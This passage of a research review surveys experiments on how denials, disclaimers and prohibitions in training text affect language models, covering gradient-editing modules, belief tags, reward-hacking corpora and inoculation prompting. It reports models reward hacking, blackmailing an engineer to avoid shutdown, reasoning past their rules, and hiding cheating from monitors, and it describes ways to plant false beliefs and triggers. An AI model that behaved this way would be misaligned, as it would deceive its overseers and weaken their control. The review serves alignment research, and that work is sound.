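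The two findings are compatible. Pythia trained on thousands of examples in which the answers agreed with statements carrying one tag and contradicted those carrying the other. Llama's fine-tuning contained no evidence that claims from famous institutions are more often true. Its pretraining data may have included such evidence, but mixed in with so much else that the signal could be weak. The signal from a warning like "the following report is false" may be weak for the same reason. For a warning to work the way the random tags did, a model would probably have to train on many claims that carry the warning, alongside other text that shows they are wrong.

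### Editing the gradient

If the gradient determines what a model learns from a document, a developer could change the gradient instead of the document. Penman did this with Goggles, a set of small neural networks that modify the gradient during fine-tuning so that a model learns a document's content as fiction.

Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with *LoRA*, a common technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. Each part of the adapter has its own editing network. For every token in the document, the network receives that part's input, the gradient at its output, and the adapter's current contribution at that point. It uses these to compute a correction, averages it over the document, and adds it to the gradient before the weights change. The third input lets the network make smaller corrections once the adapter has learned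 enough. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the editing networks, leaving an ordinary adapter.

Penman trained the module in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new adapter trains on a few documents through the module, with the usual loss. In the outer loop, Penman compares the resulting model's answers with those of a teacher and adjusts the module to bring them closer. The teacher is the same Qwen model, prompted with the source paragraph, a statement that the paragraph is fictional, and the corresponding real fact. The teacher answers as if from memory. Asked about "Crysolene-7", for example, it describes the material's reported strength but explains that the polymer, its discoverer and their institute are invented.

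The student model never sees that prompt, so its answers can match the teacher's only if the module has changed what the adapter learned from the document. The outer loop also includes unrelated questions, which the student has to answer as the original model would. This keeps the module from teaching the student to call everything fictional.

The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects in about 40,000 documents, along with four larger collections of about 10,000 documents each. Penman then tested the finished module on subjects it had never seen, using documents with no warnings. Another version of the module taught the model that the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table shows the share of answers that treated the content as false.

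| Test material | Module for "fictional" | Module for "planted test" |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic win | 94% | 99% |
| The invented dentist | 76% | 90% |
| 24 invented novelists | 89% | 93% |
| 50 invented entities | 94% | 98% |

No set scored above 22% with written warnings but no module. With the module, the model's scores on tests of common misconceptions and graduate-level science stayed within the margin of error of the original model's, and its answers about real facts near the invented ones changed only slightly more than after ordinary fine-tuning. The version trained on the "planted test" story mentioned the test in 79% of its rejections about the dentist, in 10% of those about Sheeran, and never on neutral questions.

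These checks covered real subjects that have reliable answers, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned model would also call a real but obscure person fictional. Every claim in the table was false, so a model that doubted any unfamiliar name would do well on the novelists and the invented entities. Running the same tests on true documents about little-known people would settle this.

Penman describes the effect as persisting under further training that pushes towards the claim. In the two long runs, on documents about the Olympic win and the dentist, the share of answers treating the content as false rose early and stayed high. But the module was active on those documents throughout, so these runs show only that its effect doesn't wear off during use. They didn't test what would happen if a later developer trained the model on the same documents without the module, which is the more worrying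 case for anyone who releases a model's weights.

Penman also tested a simpler method that worked as well, fine-tuning the model on the documents and the teacher's answers at the same time. The model then treated the content as false in 95% of answers about Sheeran and all answers about the dentist. But this method needs new questions and teacher answers for each subject, about 1,000 questions for the 74 novelists and entities. By contrast, a developer can train the module once and then use it on any document.

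That training takes about 190 GPU-hours, or 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a developer has to repeat it for each model, each adapter design and each message the module should convey. Penman also had to lengthen the practice runs slowly during training, and only the slowest of the five schedules tried was stable. A version with no lengthening did tolerably on short runs, but on long ones the model's score on the science test fell to 4%, compared with 43% for the original model.

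The finished module is also sensitive to the learning rate. Penman warns that the module's framing does not take effect if fine-tuning uses a lower rate than the module's own training did. But the two long runs succeeded at a tenth of that rate, so many small steps may make up for a lower rate.

All of this evidence comes from one researcher and one model with 8 billion weights. The margins of error come from reshuffling the documents for a single trained copy of each module, so they don't show how much the results would differ with another copy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the answers about Sheeran and the dentist, but the small Qwen model itself graded those about the novelists and entities. Penman checked samples by hand and with a stronger model. Whether the method works on much larger models, or in pretraining, is an open question.

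Even if it does, the module won't make a model take denials at their word. Someone has to decide which documents are false and send only those through the module, because it doesn't respond to warnings in the text. The model then learns everything in those documents as fiction. If they were auditors' reports that Aria does not delete its logs, the model would learn that the auditors' finding was made up. The module therefore suits hoaxes, stories and deliberately planted falsehoods, but not texts that truthfully deny something.

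### A tag that means "believe this"

Sutradhar and Roger trained models to believe text marked with a tag, so the tag has the opposite effect of a disclaimer. Researchers could use such a model to see how an AI behaves when it holds a false belief, without fine-tuning a new copy for each belief.

The original Qwen3-8B often went along with a false statement in the tag, but almost always cited the tag when it did. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tag. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on documents about 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

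Adding documents about the same facts helped much less. With 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the belief rate only from 28% to 32%. A model seems to learn what a marker means from seeing it applied to many subjects. The same may be true of a marker for falsehood, which would help explain why fine-tuning on thousands of documents that label a single claim false leads a model to believe the claim anyway.

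The tag also produces a shallower belief than fine-tuning on one fact does. When a user twice told the model that authoritative sources contradicted it, it conceded more often than a model fine-tuned on that fact. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that the model might only have learned to stop mentioning it.

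The tag also differs from a disclaimer in a training document because it has to be in the prompt when the model answers, whereas a disclaimer has to affect what the model stores during training. The random tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used did partly affect what the model stored. An experiment that combined the two designs would first train a model on thousands of different claims, each with a plain-English disclaimer and separate text that shows the claim to be false. It would then train the model on new claims that carry only the disclaimer, and later ask about them without it.

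## Do statements about what an AI does not do shape the model trained on them?

Documents about gravity or Ed Sheeran can change what a model believes about the world. Text about AI systems may also change how the model acts, because the model is an AI system and is usually asked to play an AI assistant. The sentence "AI assistants do not deceive their users" can make a model more honest only if the model retains the claim, including the "not", applies it to the assistant it is playing, and acts on it when the prompt doesn't mention it. Several experiments have shown that models can do this with descriptions of what an AI does. The evidence is weaker for statements about what an AI does not do, because nearly every training set that contains them also describes what the AI does instead.

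### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues also ran a harder version of their experiment with seven invented chatbots. The prompt asked an ordinary question, such as what the weather was like, and named only the company whose chatbot should reply. GPT-3 had to combine facts from two separate documents, that a firm called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. It then had to reply in German without first working through the problem in writing, although neither "Pangolin" nor "German" appeared in the prompt.

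As before, GPT-3 could act on a description only if it appeared in many wordings. The amount of text can't explain this, because the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only the share of reworded documents. This is plausibly because a model can predict a repeated sentence almost perfectly by memorising the exact words, whereas 300 rewordings share little except the claim. Adding sample replies from other chatbots improved the results further but wasn't necessary.

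Larger models did better, but succeeded only partly when they had to combine two facts. When two sources disagreed about a chatbot, the models learned to favour the more reliable source, at least when recalling the chatbot's description.

Adding a "not" to these descriptions would make a poor test, because GPT-3 normally answers English questions in English. If it trained on "Pangolin does not answer in German" and replied in English, it might have learned the denial or learned nothing. The test could only identify a model that had learned the sentence without the "not", because that model would reply in German. To measure whether a denial works, an experimenter needs a behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, so that its rate can fall.

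### When descriptions conflict with examples

Meinke and Evans tested whether statements about an assistant can outweigh examples of its behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on short exchanges in which an assistant helped people with broken objects, such as a chair, but refused to help with injured body parts, such as an infected ear. Helpful replies began with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry". The model learned the pattern, and its median probability of starting with "Sure" was 1% for body parts that weren't in the examples.

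The training data also included statements about four body parts and four objects that appeared in none of the exchanges. The statements about two of the body parts and two of the objects said, in up to 200 different wordings, that the assistant should answer questions about them. The statements about the others said that it should refuse. Meinke and Evans repeated the experiment 20 times with different items and compared the results with those of models trained on the exchanges alone.

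The statements moved the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" in the intended direction by 0.58 on the logit scale, with a margin of error of 0.36. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a probability of 1% to just under 2%. Meinke and Evans give 3% as the new probability, but that would take a shift about twice as large. Either way, the model would still refuse nearly every time. Adding statements that correctly described the assistant's behaviour in the examples might have taught the model to trust such statements, but it did not strengthen the effect.

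The statements about refusing are prohibitions, and those about answering are permissions. The reported effect combines the two, so it doesn't show whether prohibitions would work by themselves.

To check whether matching keywords could explain such shifts, Meinke and Evans used a different task, in which models wrote short profiles of teachers. In the examples, 80% of teachers from European countries were male and 80% from African countries were female, or the reverse. Other documents described teachers from a country missing from the examples, sometimes contradicting the pattern for its continent. These descriptions multiplied the odds of the described gender by about 1.7 in the largest GPT-3 model and by about 4.3 in Llama 2 7B.

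The effect shrank but did not disappear when the descriptions used "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", the words the model had to produce. It also persisted when the descriptions mentioned only a country's cities, and when the test prompt named the country's capital. The model must therefore have used some of the descriptions' meaning.

This task also offers some evidence about denials. To limit the influence of keywords, Meinke and Evans used wordings like "female" and wordings like "not male" about equally often. If the model had learned only which words appear near a country's name, the denials would have pulled it towards "male" about as strongly as the other descriptions pulled it towards "female", cancelling the effect. The model shifted clearly in the right direction, so the denials can't have pulled it the wrong way as strongly as the affirmative descriptions pulled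 it the right way. They may still have pulled it the wrong way to some extent, since the results don't separate the two wordings.

### An AI that turns down the bad option

Tice and colleagues studied the same question in pretraining, with about 15 million machine-written documents on 2,671 dilemmas. Each dilemma had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, film synopses and so on.

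The documents about well-behaved AIs describe good conduct and deny bad conduct. The researchers had models write them, with instructions to explain what the AI did, why it did it, and "why it would not do the other alternative action". They used the same instructions with the actions swapped for the documents about misbehaving AIs, so those describe bad conduct and deny good conduct.

In one of the aligned documents, a textbook chapter, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after its permissions change. It reports the gap and, in the chapter's words, "does not pursue any form of covert persistence or backdoor development". In a less reassuring aligned document, a passage from a thriller, an AI that has escaped human oversight simulates pre-emptive moves against its makers, then decides to reflect on its purpose before committing to anything.

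Both sets of documents cover the same dilemmas and discuss the same pairs of actions. A model that learned only which actions are mentioned in connection with AI would have learned much the same from either set. But the two models made misaligned choices 9% and 51% of the time, so they learned something about which action the AI took and which it rejected. Part of the difference may still come from frequency, since each document probably contains more about the chosen action than the rejected one.

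The misaligned documents had a surprisingly weak effect. After training on billions of tokens about misbehaving AIs, the model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, which is about chance.

The experiment can't show how much of the fall from 45% to 9% is due to the denials, because they always came with a description of good conduct. A side experiment provides some evidence that the denials helped. The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, which portray good conduct but presumably contain far fewer rejected temptations. The novels reduced misaligned choices much less. However, they also differed more from the test questions and spent most of their words on plot and scenery, which the researchers consider the likely reasons for the smaller effect.

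Filtering out ordinary discussion of AI as well as adding the aligned documents lowered the rate further, from 9% to 4%.

The models then went through *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. This training weakened the effect of the documents but did not remove it. With a system prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one that had also seen the aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

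After post-training, the model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text, which we would not expect if models simply copied what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has already seen a lot of it. However, misaligned documents added late in training did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

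Adding the documents late was also efficient in the aligned case. When the researchers put 500 million tokens of them into the last 1% of training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15%, compared with 13% when they spread about ten times as many tokens throughout training.

The models only chose between two written options, so the test shows what a model expects an AI assistant to do, which may differ from what it would do with real tools. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each version.

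### "Claude will NEVER reward hack"

The closest test of training a model on sentences that say what an AI does not do comes from Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score for a task without doing what the user wanted. For example, a model might rewrite the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code.

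The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two collections of documents about Claude. In one, Claude "will NEVER reward hack", and in the other it always does when given the chance. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it, and both collections use related words about equally often. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating. They also checked the models' private notes for reasoning about how to maximise reward.

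| Measure | Model | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL, the largest in a series of test models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The "never" documents reduced cheating by about a quarter in both models. Cheating also fell in every other model except the smallest, which often failed to give a sensible answer. If the models had stored only a link between Claude and reward hacking, the documents should have made them cheat more.

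The rate probably couldn't have fallen to zero. Some criteria for reward hacking were vague, such as whether a description of a painting used pretentious language, and an honest model would sometimes meet them too. The true effect on cheating may therefore be larger than the drop suggests. The effect may also be less certain than it appears, because the error bars cover only about one standard error.

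The bottom half of the table looks more like an association spreading despite the negation. After training on documents saying that Claude never reward hacks, the XL model reasoned about reward more than four times as often as before. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that the model learned what the documents asserted. Some of the documents discuss maximising reward approvingly, claiming that following the user's intent is the best way to do it. The table can't distinguish this explanation from a spreading association, but Haiku's reasoning barely changed.

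The experiment's main weakness as a test of denials is that only one of the four claims behind the "never" collection is a plain denial. The others are the claim about maximising reward, the claim that Claude aims above all to fulfil the user's intent, and the claim that Anthropic's training tasks are completely secure against reward hacking. The claim about the user's intent could have reduced cheating on its own. Training another copy of the model on the denial alone would show how much it contributes.

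The denial may also have done no harm because it was mixed with other claims. In the earlier two-feature example, plain truths about the same subject stopped a link from spreading, and the statement that Claude does what users intend is one of these truths.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the effects extended to other behaviour. They gave the Haiku models a light round of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Here they rewarded only the correct answer format. The model trained on the "never" documents was less likely to tailor its political opinions to the user's. All the models rarely tried to overwrite the test in a coding task, with rates of 0.01% after the "never" documents, 0.02% with no documents and 0.09% after the "always" documents.

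More realistic post-training weakened all of these effects. The reduction in cheating from the "never" documents survived reinforcement learning aimed at making the model helpful and harmless, but disappeared after fine-tuning on sample conversations. The most worrying effects of the "always" documents also mostly went away.

The "never" collection was large, at 92 million tokens, and the models read it three times. Most of the change in cheating had appeared after about 59 million tokens. The researchers caution that grouping so many documents on one topic at the end of pretraining makes their claims unusually prominent.

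### What developers report about their own models

Developers have also traced strange behaviour in their models to text about AI. Claude Opus 4's pretraining data contained leaked transcripts from an experiment that used a distinctive marker for the model's private notes. When Anthropic included that marker and asked an early version of the model how it was, its notes included reminders to dismiss concerns about animal welfare and to prioritise the interests of Jones Foods. It then replied politely that it was doing well.

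The invented details appeared mostly when a prompt used the marker or raised animal welfare. Anthropic mostly trained them away, but because of the leak, it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for this model.

Anthropic has made a broader claim about a different problem, blackmail by Claude Opus 4. The model blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of trials of a fictional scenario where it learned that it would be shut down. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

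The published evidence supports part of this claim. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues asked whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail or had failed to remove a tendency from pretraining. When they ran a smaller version of the post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests the tendency came from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model falls back on general expectations about AI when it isn't playing the character its developers trained.

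Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations with documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and with stories about AIs that live up to it. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories mostly had nothing to do with blackmail. They were openly fictional but still influenced the model, as the labelled falsehoods did, although here the developers wanted the influence.

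It's less clear that stories about evil AI are the source. Pretraining data is also full of thrillers, human blackmailers and desperate characters, any of which might have taught the model how such a scene usually continues. Good stories can improve a model's behaviour whether or not bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the post on X. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is more direct evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, but it doesn't show that the stories do.

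After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked them what Claude thinks and, separately, "what do you think". This was true even for Claude Opus 4.5. A statement that Claude does not do something may therefore teach a model a fact about a character named Claude without fully teaching the model to behave that way.

### Which kinds of text researchers have tried

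None of these experiments used a pure example of an in-sentence denial, prohibition, disclaimer or condemnation, the four kinds of text described at the start of this report.

| Source of evidence | What the training text contained | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Affirmative descriptions of what chatbots do | None of the four |
| Meinke and Evans, assistant task | Statements about what an assistant should answer or refuse | Prohibition, mixed with permission |
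| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents | An AI's good choice, and why it would not make the bad one | In-sentence denial, mixed with description |
| Hu and colleagues, "never" documents | A denial of reward hacking, and three supporting claims | In-sentence denial, mixed with description |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's character, what Anthropic wants it to be, and stories about good AIs | Description and norms |
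| Anthropic's leaked transcripts | Examples of an AI misbehaving, without the fictional setup | A disclaimer that got lost |

Studies that train a model only on denials about AI, only on prohibitions, or only on condemnations are hard to find, although much real writing about AI is condemnation, such as a safety researcher's report that a model deceived its testers. To test whether the disapproval matters, an experimenter would need to train one copy of a model on such reports as written and another on the same reports with the disapproval removed.

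Kutasov and colleagues allowed training documents that criticise Claude's constitution but prohibited any example of a real model acting against it, because models "could learn that this is how they behave". They report no test of this precaution. Tice and colleagues' most effective documents discuss misaligned options at length but show the AI rejecting them. The two approaches don't strictly conflict, but they reflect different guesses about how safe it is to mention the bad option. Neither group compared documents that differed only in whether they mentioned it.

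## Does knowing that a behaviour is wrong or absent change how often a model does it?

A model that has learned a denial may still act against it. Asking a model playing the invented assistant Aria whether it deletes its logs tests its *propositional knowledge*, which is what the model says is true when asked, including about itself. Giving it a delete command and a full disk tests its *behavioural propensity*, which is how likely it is to delete them. Training can change one without the other. In two experiments from 2026, models learned either that cheating was good or that it was forbidden, and in both cases their stated views poorly predicted how they behaved after further training.

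### What Aria says and what Aria does

Suppose that a model playing Aria deletes logs in 20 of every 100 tasks where it could, and researchers then train it on documents denying that Aria does this. These made-up results show how three measurements together distinguish the possible outcomes:

| Result of training | Direct question: does Aria delete its logs? | Consequence: what will an auditor find for March? | Behaviour: tasks out of 100 in which it deletes logs |
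|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the denial and acts on it | No | The records | 4 |
| Learned the denial but behaves as before | No | The records | 20 |
| Believes the opposite but rarely does it | Yes | A gap | 4 |
| Believes the opposite and does it more | Yes | A gap | 45 |

A model can answer the direct question by repeating a memorised sentence. The question about the auditor makes this harder, but it still measures only what the model says about the behaviour. The researchers also have to count how often the model does it.

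The tasks should give the model a reason to delete logs, such as a full disk or a log that records the model's own mistake. They should not mention any rule about logs, because they would then test how well the model follows its prompt. In a few extra tasks, the user should ask the model to delete the logs. If the model fails at those, it lacks the skill, and we can't infer its inclinations from its low count elsewhere.

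A developer who tests models only by asking them questions would miss the problem in a model that denies deleting logs but does delete them. They would also waste time trying to fix a model that says it deletes logs but doesn't.

### Documents in praise of cheating

Models that learn to reward hack sometimes also behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that a model associates reward hacking with bad AI systems, and so becomes more like one when it learns to cheat.

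In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model trained to view reward hacking favourably can learn it without these side effects. They used other models to generate about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) about a fictional world in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is a magazine essay dated 2035 and titled "When We Learned to Love the Hack". They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

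The documents seemed to change the model's beliefs about reward hacking. Jose and Stastny ran eleven tests of belief, including direct questions, tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly, and a debate with an opponent who argued against it. They also asked the model to judge examples of its own cheating. In every group of tests, the model took a much more favourable view of reward hacking than the original model did.

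They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems. They had made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would fail, and the system prompt described two ways to cheat. As a control, they trained other copies on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

The measure of wider misalignment was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations across 101 scenarios in which another model probed for bad behaviour, such as deception or helping with harmful requests. The other two came from tests of whether the model would use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI, and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to gain more influence.

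Learning to cheat made the original model more misaligned, and training on the documents beforehand made this worse. Models that learned to cheat without that training scored 0.25 to 0.36 across runs, while those trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 and had higher average scores on all ten measures.

Some of the gap existed before any reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9. Critics have called this kind of test unrealistic, so Jose and Stastny also calculated the average without it. On that average, learning to cheat raised the original model's score from 0.265 to 0.298. The document-trained model's score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 when it learned to cheat, but only to 0.334 when the loopholes were closed. The documents therefore made the harm from learning to cheat about four times as large. But cheating did little harm to the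 original model outside the blackmail test, so the documents had little to prevent there.

### Why the belief did not protect the model

Jose and Stastny suggest that the model had already learned to link reward hacking with misalignment during pretraining, from far more text than their documents contained. The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking but left this link in place.

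In a second experiment, which supports their view, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that reward hack also tend towards consequentialism, the view that only an action's results matter. Models that trained on these documents and then learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons for ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. So documents can create a new link between behaviours that affects what a model learns in later training, even if they fail to remove an old one.

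Jose and Stastny also suspect that the documents praising reward hacking strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. The 2035 essay shows how this could happen. It recalls a famous case of an AI cheating at a boat-racing game, which had seemed like a warning, and praises a framework that treats reward hacking "not as a symptom of misalignment". A model that stored the association but not the denial in that sentence would connect reward hacking with misalignment more strongly after reading it. This is only a possible explanation, because Jose and Stastny did not compare documents with and without such denials.

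The essay may also have excused a different behaviour from the one that was rewarded. It praises AI systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it, whereas the coding problems rewarded the model for using a loophole whether or not it mentioned it. A model could therefore judge its own silent cheating to be misconduct without contradicting the essay. However, the document-trained model also judged its own cheating more favourably, so its approval wasn't limited to loopholes that were reported.

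Jose and Stastny studied one model and one set of coding problems. They acknowledge that a larger corpus, or one about the specific ways of cheating in their tests, might have worked better.

### Rules against cheating

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied the opposite case, a model that has learned that cheating is wrong. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including never to game an evaluation and never to help anyone cause serious harm. The training used synthetic documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning with another model as judge. The constitution also contained two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. After training, the model almost always chose the preferred cheeses and American companies, so it had learned at least these parts of the constitution.

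The rule against gaming evaluations had a mixed effect even before anyone rewarded the model for breaking it. The model cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", but about as often on one set of coding problems with impossible tests.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on new problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. They still cheated less than the original on the writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks.

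In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. Models that had learned the constitution had reached 60%, but they caught up by step 120. A model that had learned the constitution without the rule against harm took about as long to catch up, so knowing that rule can't explain the delay.

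Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, so they had not simply forgotten them. In one case, the reason was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of the constitution did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. Monitors also caught a smaller share of these models' cheating on the coding problems, so knowing a rule may make a model's violations harder to spot.

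Prohibitions in the prompt have similar limits. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that system prompts forbidding reward hacking delayed and reduced it during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. But in all of these experiments, the training directly rewarded the forbidden act. A rule might influence behaviour more when training does not reward breaking it.

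### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Jose and Stastny had more success with inoculation prompting. While some models were learning to cheat, their system prompt described reward hacking as a way to help the developers understand their tests and as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". This is close to the message of the documents. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to.

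Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt, the model picked up both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, often in capitals, once the instruction was removed.

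The usual explanation is that training changes a model little when the prompt already makes the text predictable, as with the false story in Llama's system prompt. After an instruction to speak Spanish, the model already expects a Spanish answer, so it learns little from the Spanish, but the capitals are still unexpected. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away", because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour and the model doesn't need to change to account for it.

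The paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues expresses the idea as a formula. In simplified form, it is

change in ordinary behaviour = k × (rate in the training examples − rate the prompt already produces)

Here k is again the share of the learned change that remains when the prompt is gone. The formula suggests what would happen if developers labelled the same behaviour as forbidden. Suppose that a model deletes logs 5% of the time, and that the training examples show an assistant deleting them 90% of the time:

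| Label on the training examples | Rate the label produces before training | Left to learn | Rate afterwards without the label, if k is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please delete the logs" | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| None | 5% | 85 points | 90% |
| "Never delete the logs" | 1% | 89 points | 94% |

The prohibition makes the behaviour more surprising, so the model has more to learn from each example. Prohibitions don't necessarily do harm, though. If only half of the change carried over, the rate would end at about 50% with the prohibition and 13% with the request. But in either case, the prohibition would protect the model much less than the request would.

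This use of the formula goes beyond what Wichers and colleagues tested, but their experiments support the main idea. In four of five cases, prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training were better at limiting it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a small test of the formula itself, k was usually close to 1.

If the formula also applies to documents, condemning a behaviour in a safety report would do little to stop a model from learning it from the report.

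### Labels that become triggers

A label may limit the spread of a behaviour just by predicting it accurately, without presenting the behaviour as good. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, with a label in each prompt that described the slant. When they used the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training, 65% of the model's answers were even-handed. The figure was about 50% for models trained without labels or with the labels shuffled, and 82% for the original model, so accurate labels prevented about half of the loss of even-handedness.

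By the same logic, the word "forbidden" could work as a label if it always accompanied the bad behaviour and other examples showed good behaviour without the word. But the model might then learn to treat a prohibition as a cue to misbehave, and delete logs when told never to delete them.

Several experiments suggest that a prompt with the opposite meaning to the training prompt can bring a suppressed behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When trained without an inoculation prompt, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those 90 questions. When trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies almost never did so once the prompt was removed, but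 they often did when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

The results varied widely between copies, and after training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought out the behaviour. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written, and a prompt with the opposite meaning had no such effect. So a negated instruction can act as a trigger, but it doesn't always.

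In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that behave badly only when the token is in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice, always with the token present. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents.

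This result is better than Jose and Stastny's. The token had no earlier associations for the documents to overcome, and it appeared in the prompt during the harmful training. Jose and Stastny's model had to apply its belief without a reminder. But the protection was incomplete. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, prompts that negated the original instruction often still brought the bad behaviour back, although this varied between runs.

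*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour put the model into internal states close to those it had during training. Similarity between these states predicted revival better than similarity of wording or meaning. If "adopt" and "never adopt" produce similar states, both could revive the behaviour. The evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

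*Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a possible remedy in which some of the clean training examples came with a negated version of the inoculation prompt, so the model repeatedly saw the negated instruction followed by good behaviour.

### An experiment on denials

Testing how denials affect behaviour requires three sets of documents about Aria: one saying that it deletes its logs, one saying that it does not, and one that never mentions logs. The first two should match in length, genre and number of mentions, and differ only in the negation. The denials should not describe what Aria does instead, because descriptions of good behaviour could improve a model's behaviour on their own. That possibility was the main uncertainty in Anthropic's experiment with documents stating that Claude never reward hacks. A fourth set, saying that Aria keeps its logs, would show whether an affirmative statement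 works better than a denial.

The documents that never mention logs are an important control, because irrelevant documents can also change behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents that linked their new token to harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking. These lowered the misalignment rate by about 9 points on questions like those in training and 13 on others, while documents about bad behaviour lowered it by 32 and 20.

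The effect also depends on the amount of text. In the same study, 10 million tokens of documents about bad behaviour had little effect, 300 million worked best, and 1.8 billion worked less well. An experiment that tests only one amount could therefore miss the effect of denials or misjudge its strength.

Researchers should test a behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. If it deletes logs in 5% of tasks, they need about 900 tasks per model to have a good chance of detecting that training halved the rate. If it does so in 40% of tasks, they need about 80. They also need several training runs for each set of documents, because results vary between runs and testing on more tasks doesn't measure that variation. With three runs per set, the kind of test that Jose and Stastny used can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other.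 With five runs per set, the p-value can be as low as 0.008.

Researchers should measure both belief and behaviour before the documents, after them, and again after post-training. They should test the model both with and without the name Aria in its prompt, because a model can learn facts about a named character without applying them to itself. The results would then be fairly easy to interpret:

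| Effect of the denials, compared with documents that never mention logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer "yes" answers and fewer deletions | The model learned the denial and acts on it |
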